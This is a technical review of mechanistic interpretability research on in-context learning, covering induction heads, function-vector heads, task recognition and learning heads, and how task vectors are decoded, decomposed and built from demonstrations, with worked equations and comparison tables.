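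Ordinary text is so repetitive that copying helps a lot. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, found that 31.7% of the tokens in their training data complete a pair of adjacent tokens already seen in the same context, such as the second half of a recurring name. A model with induction heads can predict many of these tokens, and it has more to copy from at token 500 than at token 50. When Şahin and colleagues computed the token-loss difference only on tokens that copying can't predict, the sudden jump that normally appears early in training disappeared.

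Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) found the same split in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, where they ran the ablations with exclusion on three models with up to 3 billion weights. In all three, removing function-vector heads reduced few-shot performance more, and removing induction heads reduced token-loss difference more. They also removed 9% of the heads and measured the damage at each position in a 4,096-token text. The damage levelled off early when they removed function-vector heads, but kept growing through the text when they removed induction heads.

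One of the three models was an ordinary transformer. Kapl and colleagues built the second from four layers by repeatedly duplicating layers during training. The third runs one block of layers twice on every input. The second and third models both relied more on induction heads than the ordinary one did, even for few-shot tasks. In the model with duplicated layers, ten of the twelve strongest induction heads descended from two heads in the original four layers. How much a model relies on induction heads therefore depends partly on how its developers built it.

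Some of the remaining evidence for induction heads is about copying. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports that removing the single strongest induction head significantly reduced in-context learning in three small models, with 125 to 410 million weights, but had a weak effect or none in the GPT-2 family. The paper measured in-context learning by how well a model completes a copied sequence, which is what induction heads do by definition. Even on this test, removing the feed-forward block in the same layer reduced performance at least as much.

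### Whether function-vector heads start as induction heads

The seven Pythia models come with saved copies from different stages of training, and Yin and Steinhardt scored the heads in eight of these copies. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Few-shot accuracy began to rise when the induction heads appeared and kept rising as the function-vector scores grew.

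Many of the final function-vector heads had high induction scores early in training, which then fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt saw no head change in the other direction. They offer two conjectures to explain this:

- The precursor conjecture is that induction heads are an early version of function-vector heads. The model learns simple copying first, and some of the copying heads later develop into something more useful.
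- The combination conjecture is that function-vector heads do induction together with something else. Their induction scores fall because they now divide their attention among several jobs.

Yin and Steinhardt think their ablations count against the combination conjecture, because removing function-vector heads that aren't induction heads still hurts few-shot accuracy. But they spared only the top 2% of induction heads. The average function-vector head is at the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, so many of the heads they removed probably still did some induction, which weakens the objection. Yin and Steinhardt acknowledge that the precursor conjecture doesn't explain the function-vector heads that never had a high induction score.

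*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) describes heads that fit the combination conjecture quite well. The task is addition in which every answer is one too high. A group of heads writes a "+1" function into the hidden state at the equals sign, and each head supplies a different part of the function. The mechanism has the same structure as induction, but the heads carry forward an operation instead of a token.

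Yin and Steinhardt suggested testing the precursor conjecture by removing induction heads during training. Şahin and colleagues ran a similar test with a training method called HAPAX. They trained two models, each with 1 billion weights, from scratch on the same text. For one model, they excluded from the training loss every token it could have predicted by copying a repeated pair, so training did little to encourage induction.

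This suppressed copying. After 5,000 steps, the ordinary model continued a repeated random sequence 93.7% of the time, compared with 13.3% for the HAPAX model. Leaving out the same number of tokens at random made almost no difference (93.5%), so the effect came from the choice of tokens.

Few-shot ability remained. The table shows average accuracy, with five demonstrations per task, on 34 tasks that require a new answer, such as naming a country's capital.

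| Test | Ordinary training | HAPAX |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations chosen freely | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| No demonstration has the same answer as the query | 15.1% | 22.1% |

The ordinary model did worse when no demonstration shared the query's answer, which suggests that it had been copying some answers from the demonstrations. The HAPAX model's lead on this test may be partly due to the test's design, because a model that rarely copies has an advantage when every answer in the demonstrations is wrong for the query.

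Function-vector heads still developed in the HAPAX model and mattered for these tasks, and few-shot ability appeared at about the same time in both models. This counts against the idea that a model must first form strong induction heads. The precursor conjecture could still hold, because the HAPAX model had some induction heads, though fewer and weaker ones, and these may be enough to start from. The evidence is also limited because the main results come from one training run per method and both models were poor at the tasks.

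### Finding the possible answers and choosing among them

Ablation measures how much a model needs a head, but not what the head contributes. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) compares the roles of two kinds of heads in translation: function-vector heads and "concept induction heads", which copy the meaning of an earlier word instead of the exact token. Removing either kind lowers translation accuracy, so ablation alone doesn't distinguish their roles. Moving the outputs of function-vector heads from one prompt into another changed the language of the answer, while moving those of concept induction heads changed its meaning.

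In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Cho and Inoue propose a more general division of labor, building on an earlier distinction between two parts of in-context learning. Task recognition means identifying the set of possible answers, such as "positive" and "negative" for film reviews. Task learning means working out which answer goes with which input. A model capable only of task recognition would answer every review with one of the two words but be correct about half the time.

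To find the heads responsible for each part, Yang, Cho and Inoue look at how a head's output at the last token, $a$, would affect the scores of the answer words. Let $u_y$ be the unembedding's row for answer $y$, and let $P$ be the projection onto the space that these rows span, so that $Pa$ is the part of the output that lies in this space. The recognition score is the length of that part:

$$\text{TR} = \lVert P a \rVert$$

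The learning score is the average amount by which the head raises the right answer, $y^*$, above each wrong answer, $y'$, divided by the recognition score:

$$\text{TL} = \frac{\text{average over } y' \text{ of } \; a \cdot (u_{y^*} - u_{y'})}{\lVert P a \rVert}$$

In an invented example, hidden states have three numbers, the row for "positive" is $(2, 1, 0)$, the row for "negative" is $(2, -1, 0)$, and the right answer is "positive". The two rows span all vectors whose last number is 0.

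| Head output | Change to "positive" | Change to "negative" | Recognition score | Learning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0, 0) | +6 | +6 | 3 | 0 |
| (0, 1, 2) | +1 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| (−3, 0, 0) | −6 | −6 | 3 | 0 |

The head that outputs $(3, 0, 0)$ only makes both answer words more likely than other words, while the head that outputs $(0, 1, 2)$ helps to choose between them. For both scores, Yang, Cho and Inoue add up a head's results over 50 queries. A head that always favors "positive" therefore gains on positive reviews and loses on negative ones, and only a head that tracks the right answer gets a high learning score.

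As the last row of the table shows, a head that makes both answer words less likely gets the same recognition score as one that makes them more likely, because the score is a length and has no sign. The learning score measures direction and ignores strength, so an output of $(0, 0.1, 2)$ would also score 2, although it barely changes the answer. Dividing by the recognition score also tends to keep strong recognition heads off the learning list, so some of the separation between the two lists is built into the formulas. The ablations are therefore important for showing that the heads do different things.

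### Removing and injecting the two kinds

Yang, Cho and Inoue removed the top 3% of each kind, about 31 heads, from Llama 3 8B. They tested the model on seven classification datasets with eight demonstrations per prompt. They recorded its accuracy and how often it gave any of the possible answers, right or wrong.

Without the recognition heads, the share of outputs that were possible answers for the task fell from nearly 100% to about 20%, and accuracy fell with it. Without the learning heads, accuracy fell by about 30%, but the share of possible answers fell by only about 10%. The model still usually gave one of the possible answers, but it chose the correct one less often.

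They also changed the demonstrations, to see whether removing a kind of head still matters once its job is gone:

- When they scrambled the letters of the demonstration texts and kept the labels, removing the learning heads made little difference, while removing the recognition heads still did great damage.
- When they replaced the labels with arbitrary ones such as "0" and "1", removing the recognition heads that they had found with the original labels mattered much less. The learning heads mattered as much as before.
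- When they swapped the labels, so that bad reviews were "positive", removing the learning heads raised accuracy.

The results for scrambled and arbitrary labels fit the proposed division well, but the result for swapped labels raises a doubt about the name "task learning". Yang, Cho and Inoue explain that result by saying that the swap invalidates the mapping these heads had captured. If so, the heads keep connecting good reviews with "positive" even when the demonstrations label them "negative", which looks more like knowledge from training than learning from the prompt. The heads also attend mostly to the query, whereas recognition heads attend more to the labels in the demonstrations. But if the learning heads only detected the query's sentiment, removing them should still hurt performance when the demonstrations are scrambled, and it barely does. They may well process the query and depend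 on other heads for the relevant information from the demonstrations.

Recognition heads seem to be more general than learning heads. In Llama models, removing the recognition heads found on one film-review dataset brought accuracy close to zero on another set of film reviews and on two datasets about whether one statement follows from another. Learning heads varied much more from dataset to dataset.

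For the injection test, Yang, Cho and Inoue built function vectors from one kind of head at a time and added them at the middle layer of a zero-shot prompt. On the classification datasets, vectors from recognition heads restored Llama 3 8B to about its accuracy with demonstrations, while vectors from learning heads had a weaker effect. This makes sense if a model given only a film review fails mostly because it doesn't know to answer "positive" or "negative". Yang and colleagues' learned vector for film reviews seemed to supply the same missing information. In two Qwen models, which already did better than Llama without demonstrations, both kinds of vector worked about equally well.

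The order reversed when models had to write a film review with a given sentiment. Another language model rated the reviews from 0 to 10, and vectors from learning heads led to better ratings than vectors from recognition heads in most models. In Yi 34B, steering made the reviews worse than not steering. A review has no short list of possible answers, so recognising the list is of little use. The heads' scores are also harder to interpret here, because Yang, Cho and Inoue had to compute them from the words "positive" and "negative" instead of from the reviews.

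The recognition heads are in deeper layers than the learning heads. This doesn't necessarily mean that the model learns the task before recognizing it, because the heads' scores describe the order in which heads change the scores of the answer words. Yang, Cho and Inoue followed the hidden state through the layers and found that it favored the right label over the wrong ones after only a few layers. At that point it still favored many unrelated words over all the labels, and the labels overtook those words much later.

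### Where induction heads fit

Yang, Cho and Inoue treat induction heads as a subset of the recognition heads. The top 10% of induction heads rank, on average, around the top 20% for recognition but only around the top 50% for learning, about where random heads would rank. Removing induction heads had nearly the same effect as removing recognition heads, in that the model stopped giving any of the possible answers. This fits with the fact that, at the last arrow of a country-capital prompt, an induction head can raise the scores of the answers already given.

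It is harder to reconcile with Yin and Steinhardt, who found that removing induction heads hardly affected few-shot accuracy in larger models if they left the function-vector heads in place. They report no overlap between the two kinds of head in most models, though the scores for the two kinds are correlated, but Yang, Cho and Inoue cite them as having found a strong overlap.

The main reason for the conflict is probably that the two studies mean different things by an induction head. Yin and Steinhardt measured attention in repeated random text. Yang, Cho and Inoue used real prompts with demonstrations and added up the attention that a head gives, at the final colon, to the labels of all the demonstrations:

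$$\text{IH} = \sum_{q} \sum_{k \in I_q} c_q(\text{last} \to k)$$

Here $q$ runs over 50 queries, $I_q$ is the set of label positions in the prompt for query $q$, and $c_q(\text{last} \to k)$ is the share of attention that goes from the last token to position $k$. An induction head should score well on this, because each label follows a colon. Any other head that attends to the labels would also score well, and Todd's function-vector heads mostly attend to them. Some of the "induction heads" in this study may therefore be function-vector heads, and the main ablation didn't exclude them.

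The two studies also used different tasks. In classification, the right label is usually somewhere in the demonstrations, so a head that copies labels can be useful. Şahin and colleagues saw this in three tasks that ask about whole sentences, where the ordinary model scored 39.2% and the HAPAX model 9.4%. When no demonstration had the same answer as the query, the ordinary model fell to 4.7%, and the HAPAX model scored 18.1%. Yin and Steinhardt's 19 tasks were more varied, and copying a label would help with fewer of them.

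A fair test would score the heads of one model both by their attention to labels and by their indirect effects. Researchers could then remove the heads that attend to labels but have small indirect effects, and measure how the model performs on classification and on tasks like naming country capitals. If performance drops only on classification, both studies' findings would hold for their own tasks. Until someone runs this test, it is reasonable to think that induction-like heads help a model find answers already in the prompt, and that producing a new answer depends mainly on function-vector heads.

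### Two circuits in a small transformer

Large models contain too many heads for anyone to trace the whole computation, so *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) studied a two-layer network and texts made of ten symbols. A Markov chain, here a table of probabilities, generated each text. In one chain B might follow A 70% of the time, and in another 10%. The network trained on texts from a fixed number of chains, $K$, and had to predict the next symbol without being told which chain had produced the text.

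The network has two good ways to predict what comes after A. It can predict whatever has followed A so far in the text, which works for any chain. Or it can infer which of the $K$ chains produced the text and use the probabilities stored in its weights, which takes less text but fails on a chain that wasn't in the training data.

Gibson and colleagues found a separate circuit for each strategy. The counting strategy uses an induction circuit. A head in the first layer records which symbol came before each one, and a head in the second layer attends to the symbols that followed earlier occurrences of the current symbol. The second head averages over all of these symbols, so the circuit predicts a probability for each possible next symbol instead of copying one.

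In the circuit that identifies the chain, the second layer doesn't look for matches. The first layer turns each pair of neighbouring symbols into a vector $\lambda$, and the second layer's attention averages these vectors over the text:

$$\varphi_n = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda(s_{i-1}, s_i), \qquad \hat\pi_n = \psi(s_n, \varphi_n)$$

The last feed-forward block, $\psi$, combines the average with the current symbol, $s_n$, to predict the next one. Gibson and colleagues call $\varphi_n$ a task vector. It corresponds to $\theta$ in Hendel's equation, and $\psi$ corresponds to $f$. When they took this vector from a text generated by one chain and inserted it into a run on text from another, the network predicted according to the first chain.

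They call the whole circuit a "task recognition head", although it spans both layers and needs the feed-forward blocks. Every chain here uses the same ten symbols, and the circuit identifies the rule that connects them. A recognition head in the work of Yang, Cho and Inoue instead promotes a set of possible answers.

The circuit that develops depends on how varied the training data is. With fewer than about 94 chains, the network learned to identify the chain and never formed an induction circuit. With more chains, the induction circuit formed first. With up to an estimated 7,000 chains, the network would then switch to identifying the chain if trained long enough, because the stored probabilities predict the training texts better.

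The lower threshold depends on which circuit the network learns faster. When Gibson and colleagues slowed the learning of the induction circuit, the threshold roughly doubled. When they helped the other circuit by giving the network the identity of the chain in its input, the threshold rose about tenfold. The mechanism a network ends up with can therefore depend on which circuit develops faster early in training.

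The switch in the middle range resembles what Yin and Steinhardt saw in Pythia. In the small network, second-layer attention first matches symbols, as an induction head does, and later spreads over the whole text to build a task vector. But the small network loses the ability to handle new chains when it switches, whereas few-shot accuracy in Pythia kept improving. Nobody has fully traced either circuit in a large model, where tasks require facts as well as symbol frequencies.

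The circuit that builds a task vector can also handle new chains. Gibson and colleagues built a simplified version of the network that could not form an induction circuit. It predicted texts from unseen chains well if it had trained on enough different chains and its task vector could hold about 100 numbers, one for each ordered pair of the ten symbols. A task vector can therefore, in principle, describe a rule that the network has never seen. In the full network that had memorised its chains, the vectors seemed to encode which chain was likely in use rather than the chain's probabilities.

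## What a task vector contains and how it forms

Injecting a vector can show that it makes the model do a task, but not what its few thousand numbers encode. One way to find out with little compute is to pass the vector through the unembedding and list the highest-scoring words. Hendel and colleagues did this for whole hidden states, and Todd and colleagues did it for function vectors.

### The words a vector favors

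| Vector | Task | Some of the highest-scoring words |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state, LLaMA 13B | Country to capital | Paris, its, capital, central, Conc |
| Hidden state, LLaMA 13B | French to English | Mason, gram, immer, Santi, latin |
| Hidden state, Pythia 12B | Country to capital | the, in, a, C, N |
| Function vector, GPT-J | Country to capital | Moscow, Bangkok, Paris, London, Madrid |
| Function vector, GPT-J | Singular to plural | cards, stocks, helmets, items, phones |
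| Function vector, GPT-J | Antonym | lesser, counterpart, wrong, negate, destroy |
| Function vector, GPT-J | English to French | masc, embr, è |

Most function vectors decode to the kind of word the task calls for, such as capitals or plural nouns. The antonym vector instead decodes to words about opposition, perhaps because almost any word can be an antonym, so there is no typical answer. The English-French vector decodes to fragments.

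For French to English in LLaMA 13B, the task vector's top 20 words include "English" and "translate", which never appeared in the prompt. Hendel and colleagues conclude that the vector carries meaningful information about the task. The evidence is thin because most of the 20 words have no clear connection to translation and some also turn up for unrelated tasks. "Gram" is in the top ten for turning verbs into their "-ing" form, and "Conc" is in the top ten for capitals. Lists from random vectors would show how often a reader can find a relevant word by chance.

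A vector can convey a task even when it decodes to a list of nonsense. In Pythia 12B, the capitals vector decodes mostly to single letters and common words, yet injecting it raises accuracy from 19% to 58%. The top five words for GPT-J's past-tense vector are all past-tense verbs, but that vector recovers only 19.7% of the model's correct answers, compared with 44.7% for the English-French vector. The unembedding is suited to the last layer's hidden states, but these vectors come from earlier layers. Similarly, the early vectors that Yang and colleagues learned decoded to fragments until the later layers had rotated them towards the answer words.

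### Rebuilding a vector from its words

If a function vector worked only by making certain words more likely, any other vector that favored the same words should work equally well. Todd and colleagues tested this in GPT-J. They recorded the word probabilities $D(v_t)$ that the unembedding gives for a vector $v_t$, kept the $k$ most probable words, and called the resulting distribution $Q_{tk}$. Then they searched for a new vector that decodes to the same distribution:

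$$\hat{v}_{tk} = \arg\min_{v}\; \text{CE}\big(Q_{tk},\, D(v)\big)$$

Here CE is the cross-entropy, which is lowest when the two distributions agree. The table shows how the copies did on zero-shot prompts.

| Task | Original vector | Copy matching the top 100 words | Copy matching all words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 48.2% | 4.8% | 39.6% |
| Capitalize | 70.5% | 5.7% | 51.5% |
| Country to capital | 83.2% | 58.1% | 29.0% |
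| English to French | 44.7% | 4.8% | 42.0% |
| Present to past tense | 19.7% | 4.4% | 6.8% |
| Singular to plural | 47.0% | 23.3% | 27.4% |

The 100-word copies matched their target distributions almost perfectly, so they didn't fail because of a poor match. The result rules out the idea that a function vector works just by promoting its top 100 words. Capitals are a partial exception, perhaps because there are fewer than 200 of them, so 100 words cover many of the answers. The score for capitals also varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 18.5 points.

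The last column is harder to interpret. The unembedding turns 4,096 numbers into about 50,000 scores, so in principle the full set of scores should almost completely determine the vector's direction. A perfect match would then have produced nearly the original vector, except perhaps for its length. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from small errors in the match. If so, the later layers depend on parts of the vector that barely affect any word's score.

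Todd and colleagues also give an argument from antonyms against a simpler account of function vectors. In older language models that assign each word a fixed vector, adding the same offset to a country's vector often gives roughly its capital's vector. No fixed offset can do this for antonyms. If $w$ is the vector for "big" and $w'$ the vector for "small", the offset $v$ would have to satisfy

$$w + v = w', \qquad w' + v = w$$

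Substituting one equation into the other gives $2v = 0$, so the offset would be zero and "big" would equal "small". But GPT-J's antonym vector works, so the later layers must combine it with the query word in a more complicated way than addition.

### Adding and subtracting tasks

Vectors for whole tasks can sometimes be combined by addition, even though a single vector doesn't act on words that way. Todd and colleagues made function vectors for tasks whose input is a list, such as "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France". First-Copy returns Italy, First-Capital returns Rome and Last-Copy returns France. From these three they built a vector for a fourth task, Last-Capital, which should return Paris:

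$$v_{\text{Last-Capital}} = v_{\text{Last-Copy}} + v_{\text{First-Capital}} - v_{\text{First-Copy}}$$

Suppose each vector is the sum of two parts, one for which item to pick and one for what to do with it. The parts for "first" and "copy" then cancel, leaving those for "last" and "capital".

They did the same for seven other tasks. The table gives GPT-J's accuracy on all queries, including those that the model gets wrong when given demonstrations.

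| Task, applied to the last item | Ten demonstrations | Vector from demonstrations | Vector from addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 32% | 15% | 60% |
| Capitalize the first letter | 75% | 76% | 95% |
| Product to company | 35% | 30% | 41% |
| Capitalize | 91% | 64% | 76% |
| Present to past tense | 89% | 18% | 29% |
| Singular to plural | 90% | 28% | 29% |
| Antonym | 25% | 2% | 7% |
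| English to French | 45% | 16% | 6% |

The vector from addition beat ten demonstrations on three tasks. On capitals it scored almost twice as high, so GPT-J can do the task much better than it does with ten demonstrations. The demonstrations may not have made clear which country in the list mattered. It would be useful to test a plain country-capital vector on these lists, because the model might pick the last country by default, since it is nearest to the arrow.

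Addition failed most clearly on English to French, where the added vector did worse than even the ordinary function vector. Todd and colleagues suggest that addition works when separate mechanisms pick a word and transform it. That fits the successes but doesn't predict which tasks will fail, because picking the last word should be as separate from translating it as from naming its capital.

### Features for detecting and executing a task

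Word lists describe a vector only through its effect on the output. A sparse autoencoder offers a different vocabulary. It is a small network that learns to rewrite a hidden state $x$ as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary:

$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad x \approx W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each entry of $f$ is the strength of one feature. Training penalises active features, so most entries are zero for any one hidden state. Researchers name a feature by reading the passages that activate it most.

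Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, applied this to task vectors, mainly in the first version of Gemma with 2 billion weights. Their vectors are averages of the arrows' hidden states over many prompts. When they passed these averages through the autoencoder, they got more than ten active features, most of them irrelevant, and the rebuilt vector worked less well. An average of many hidden states is unlike the single states that autoencoders learn from. They therefore tuned the features' strengths, $\theta$, by gradient descent:

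$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log p(y \mid x,\, v_\theta) + \lambda \lVert \theta \rVert_1$$

The loss falls when the rebuilt vector $v_\theta$ makes the right answer more likely on zero-shot prompts and when it uses fewer features. Tuning to minimize this loss removed about 70% of the active features and kept the vector's effect. But the tuning uses the correct answers, so the cleaned vector is partly learned. Its features help with the task but may not be the ones that mattered most in the original vector.

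Some of the surviving features, which Kharlapenko and colleagues call task-execution features, are active just before the model completes a task. For example, one antonym feature is active on "and" in "hot and cold", just before the opposite appears. They also searched for other features that affect the answer and found task-detection features, which are active when a task has just been completed, as on "cold". The table shows which tokens in a prompt with demonstrations account for each kind's activity.

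| Token | Task-execution features | Task-detection features |
|---|---|---|
| Arrow | 89.80% | 0.0% |
| Output of a demonstration | 6.46% | 96.76% |
| Input of a demonstration | 3.2% | 3.22% |
| Line break | 0.54% | 0.01% |

Detection features worked best at layer 11 and execution features at layer 12, so information could pass from the detection features to the execution features. To test this, Kharlapenko and colleagues removed the detection features and measured the execution features for the same task. The execution features became much weaker for most tasks, but hardly changed for naming a person's profession or turning verbs into their "-ing" form. The researchers kept every head's attention fixed, so the test measures the effect on what the heads copy, not on where they attend.

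Injecting a single execution feature usually helped only one task. The main exceptions were translation tasks, which share a general execution feature and need another feature to specify the language. This resembles the proposed split of translation into a target language and a meaning.

The features leave much of the computation unexplained. Kharlapenko and colleagues kept a set of features $C$, removed the rest, and measured how much of the full model's performance $m(M)$ remained above the level $m(\emptyset)$ with every feature removed:

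$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}$$

Keeping about 500 features, counted separately for each type of token, gave a score of 0.6. The search covered only layers 10 to 17 of the model's 18, so it can't show how the detection features arise from the text.

### Splitting a vector by its answer words

In a classification task, one can define the parts of a vector in advance instead of searching for them. Horiba, Cho and Yakoh (2026), in *Task Vectors Can Be Linearly Decomposed into Interpretable and Controllable Components*, split each vector into a part that favors all the labels, a part that favors one label over the others, and a remainder. The first two correspond to the task recognition and task learning that Yang, Cho and Inoue looked for in attention heads. With $u_y$ for the unembedding's row for label $y$, and $K$ labels, the two directions are

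$$d_{\text{TR}} = \sum_{y} u_y, \qquad d_{\text{TL}}(y) = u_y - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \neq y} u_j$$

Suppose again that the row for "positive" is $(2, 1, 0)$ and the row for "negative" is $(2, -1, 0)$. The recognition direction is $(4, 0, 0)$ and the learning direction is $(0, 2, 0)$. A task vector $(8, 1, 5)$ then splits into a recognition part $(8, 0, 0)$, a learning part $(0, 1, 0)$ and a remainder $(0, 0, 5)$. In real models, Horiba and colleagues measure distances below the last layer by giving more weight to differences that would change the label probabilities.

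They then changed the balance of the parts:

$$v(\alpha, \beta) = \alpha\, v_{\text{TR}} + \beta\, v_{\text{TL}} + v_{\perp}$$

With $\alpha = \beta = 1$ this is the original vector. They tried 42 settings between 0 and 2, choosing each one based on the earlier results. They rescaled every vector to the length of the hidden state it was added to. Some results on examples they hadn't used in the search are below.

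| Model and task | Vector from an instruction, original → rebalanced | Vector from demonstrations, original → rebalanced |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, film reviews | 11.2% → 79.6% | 80.4% → 82.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, news topics | 0.0% → 50.6% | 59.0% → 63.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, film reviews | 0.4% → 84.2% | 69.8% → 85.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, news topics | 14.8% → 65.8% | 57.6% → 67.6% |

Across two models and four tasks, rebalancing improved scores by an average of 42.6 points for vectors from instructions and 7.7 points for vectors from demonstrations. The comparison favors the rebalanced vector, because Horiba and colleagues tested both vectors at the layer where the rebalanced one did best. The instruction vector that scored 0.4% was tested at the last of 32 layers, where extracted vectors rarely work.

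In a fairer test, they used the layer where the original vector did best and compared their two label-based directions with random ones. Rebalancing along random directions sometimes helped too, but the label-based directions did clearly better for vectors from instructions and only slightly better for vectors from demonstrations. On a harder task, spotting implied commitments and refusals in Japanese financial texts, rebalancing helped the 1-billion-parameter model in its later layers and did little for the 8-billion-parameter model.

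Injected alone, the recognition part changed the model's preference for the labels over other words but barely affected its choice between the labels. The learning part changed that choice. However, the word "learning" overstates what this part does, because it is the same vector for every query. It can select the right label only if later layers combine it with the review, and otherwise it just favors one label.

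Lowering $\beta$ may remove a bias towards one label, which might explain why the best settings for instruction vectors in the 1-billion-weight model often had a small $\beta$. Horiba and colleagues suggest instead that the correct label often already ranks above the other labels and only has to rise above the rest of the vocabulary. Counting how often the model gives each label before and after rebalancing would help decide between the two explanations.

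### How demonstrations add up

A function vector is an average over many prompts, so it hides what any one demonstration contributed. In *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore made a separate vector for each prompt by summing the outputs of the function-vector heads at the prompt's last token. They worked mainly with the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and used three, five or ten demonstrations.

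To isolate demonstration $i$, they blocked the last token's attention to everything except that demonstration and the query, and recorded the resulting vector $v_i$. They then fitted the full vector as a weighted sum:

$$v \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, v_i$$

They fitted one weight per position across a batch of prompts, so the second demonstration has the same $w_2$ regardless of its content. The weighted sum still matched the full vector closely, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925, and accounted for at least 87.5% of the variance. When injected into zero-shot prompts, it recovered most of the full vector's effect.

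The injection test is more convincing than the similarity, which would be weak evidence alone because function vectors for different tasks can also point in nearly the same direction. Some of the additivity follows from how attention works, since a head outputs a weighted average of what it reads. But the architecture doesn't guarantee that one set of weights will suit many different prompts and a whole group of heads. The small network that Gibson and colleagues studied built its task vector in a similar way, by averaging over the pairs of symbols in a text.

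### Clear demonstrations count for more

With ordinary prompts, function-vector heads mostly attend more to later demonstrations than to earlier ones. To test whether content also matters, Wang and colleagues mixed clear demonstrations with about twice as many ambiguous ones. In a past-tense prompt, for example, "put → put" is also consistent with copying the word, but "go → went" is not. They varied the positions of the clear demonstrations so that recency wouldn't explain the result.

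The heads attended more to clear demonstrations than to ambiguous ones, even when the researchers prevented the demonstrations from exchanging information. This preference disappeared when the researchers replaced the keys of ambiguous demonstrations with keys from clear ones, so it depends on the keys that a head compares with the last token.

The preference for clear demonstrations grew when each demonstration could draw on earlier ones. In one past-tense test, three of the ten demonstrations were clear, so an even split would have given them 30% of the attention. They received 32% when demonstrations could not draw on earlier ones and 61% when they could, so nearly all of the preference on this task came from access to earlier demonstrations. In prompts without ambiguous demonstrations, this access instead spread attention more evenly between early and late ones.

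The exchange between demonstrations could improve the vector by changing where the heads attend or by changing what they copy. Wang and colleagues separated these by taking each from a run with or without the exchange. Let $F(1, 0)$ be the vector's accuracy when only the attention comes from the run with the exchange, and $F(0, 1)$ its accuracy when only the copied content does. The contribution of attention is then

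$$\phi_{\text{attention}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[F(1,0) - F(0,0)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[F(1,1) - F(0,1)\big]$$

The formula averages the gain from changing attention first and the gain from changing it second. With invented accuracies of $F(0,0) = 40\%$, $F(0,1) = 44\%$, $F(1,0) = 60\%$ and $F(1,1) = 66\%$, attention would contribute 21 points and copied content the other 5. In the experiments, attention usually contributed more than copied content, and its contribution was more often positive. Changes in the copied content sometimes made the vector worse.

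Wang and colleagues also replaced either the demonstrations or the query before computing the last token's side of the comparison. On most ambiguous tasks, replacing the query reduced total attention to the demonstrations, while replacing the demonstrations shifted attention from clear demonstrations to ambiguous ones. Which demonstrations receive attention therefore depends more on the other demonstrations than on the query, except in the capitalization task, where the query mattered more.

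This conflicts with a popular theoretical model of in-context learning, in which a simplified attention layer predicts

$$\hat{y} = \eta \sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i\, (x_i \cdot x_{\text{query}})$$

Here $\eta$ is a constant, and a demonstration counts for more when its input $x_i$ resembles the query. For the query "Egypt", such a model would rely more on demonstrations with similar countries. The function-vector heads instead give more weight to the demonstrations that best identify the task. But the formula comes from work on predicting numbers, and Wang and colleagues tested only simple word tasks. Other heads may still compare the demonstrations with the query.

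### The vector appears just before the answer

The additive account describes how information reaches the last token. Li and colleagues found that in prompts of the form "Q: Germany A: Berlin", this token (the colon before the answer) is nearly the only one that yields a working task vector.

Yet the hidden states of other tokens also contain information about the task. The researchers trained linear classifiers to tell 14 tasks apart from a single hidden state, with 100 examples per task and a quarter of them held out for testing. In the Gemma 3 models, once the prompt contained a full demonstration, accuracy was nearly perfect at all the recurring tokens, compared with about 7% for guessing. Different tasks use different words, which makes the classification easier, but accuracy stayed high among tasks that share a vocabulary.

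A model can therefore keep track of the task throughout the prompt without holding a vector that would make it do the task. Han, Song and colleagues found that a small transformer became more accurate as its hidden states for different tasks became easier to separate. But the Gemma results show that states a classifier can separate almost perfectly may still give near-zero accuracy when injected, so separability isn't sufficient. The information that identifies a task does overlap somewhat with the information that makes the model do it. Li and colleagues partly restored some tasks by injecting the state from the colon after "Q" at the colon before the answer.

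As the number of demonstrations grew, the Gemma models' vectors for the same task became more alike and shorter on average. In some Qwen3 models they became more varied and longer, so similarity and shortness aren't general signs of a better vector. More demonstrations usually improved the vectors, but counting colors or fruits in a list was an exception. The Gemma models themselves improved a lot at this task, but with 32 demonstrations the vectors recovered less than half of the models' accuracy. Counting may require intermediate steps that one hidden state doesn't preserve.

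### Several tasks in one prompt

If the contributions of demonstrations to a task vector add up, a prompt that demonstrates two tasks should produce a vector that contains both. Suppose the vector for capitals is $(2, 0)$ and the vector for continents is $(0, 2)$. A prompt with equal weight on each task would give $(1, 1)$, and after "Egypt" the later layers might make both "Cairo" and "Africa" more likely. Wang and colleagues propose this as a possible explanation for task superposition, the previously reported ability of models to do several tasks at once. They didn't test it directly, and they note that the tasks could still compete in later layers.

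The heads also may not weight all demonstrations equally. In the steering test by Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, the model usually did the task shown last, even though that task had fewer demonstrations. Heads giving more weight to later demonstrations could explain this, but so could other parts of the model favoring the most recent task.

Li and colleagues tested tasks that come one after another by giving models three words and demonstrating a different operation for each, with the answers separated by commas. The vector from the colon before the answers made the model do the first operation but not the later ones. When the operation was the same for every word, such as giving its antonym, one vector was sometimes enough for the whole answer.

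The vectors for a single antonym, for three antonyms and for an antonym followed by another task were similar but distinguishable. The differences may carry some information about what comes next, or just reflect the different words in the prompts. Either way, these vectors weren't enough to make the model do the later operations. Vectors for those operations appeared at the commas, just before each new answer. Injecting vectors at the commas alone didn't restore the full ability, and Li and colleagues think the later operations are spread over the colon and the commas.

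## When one vector is not enough, and how to test for it

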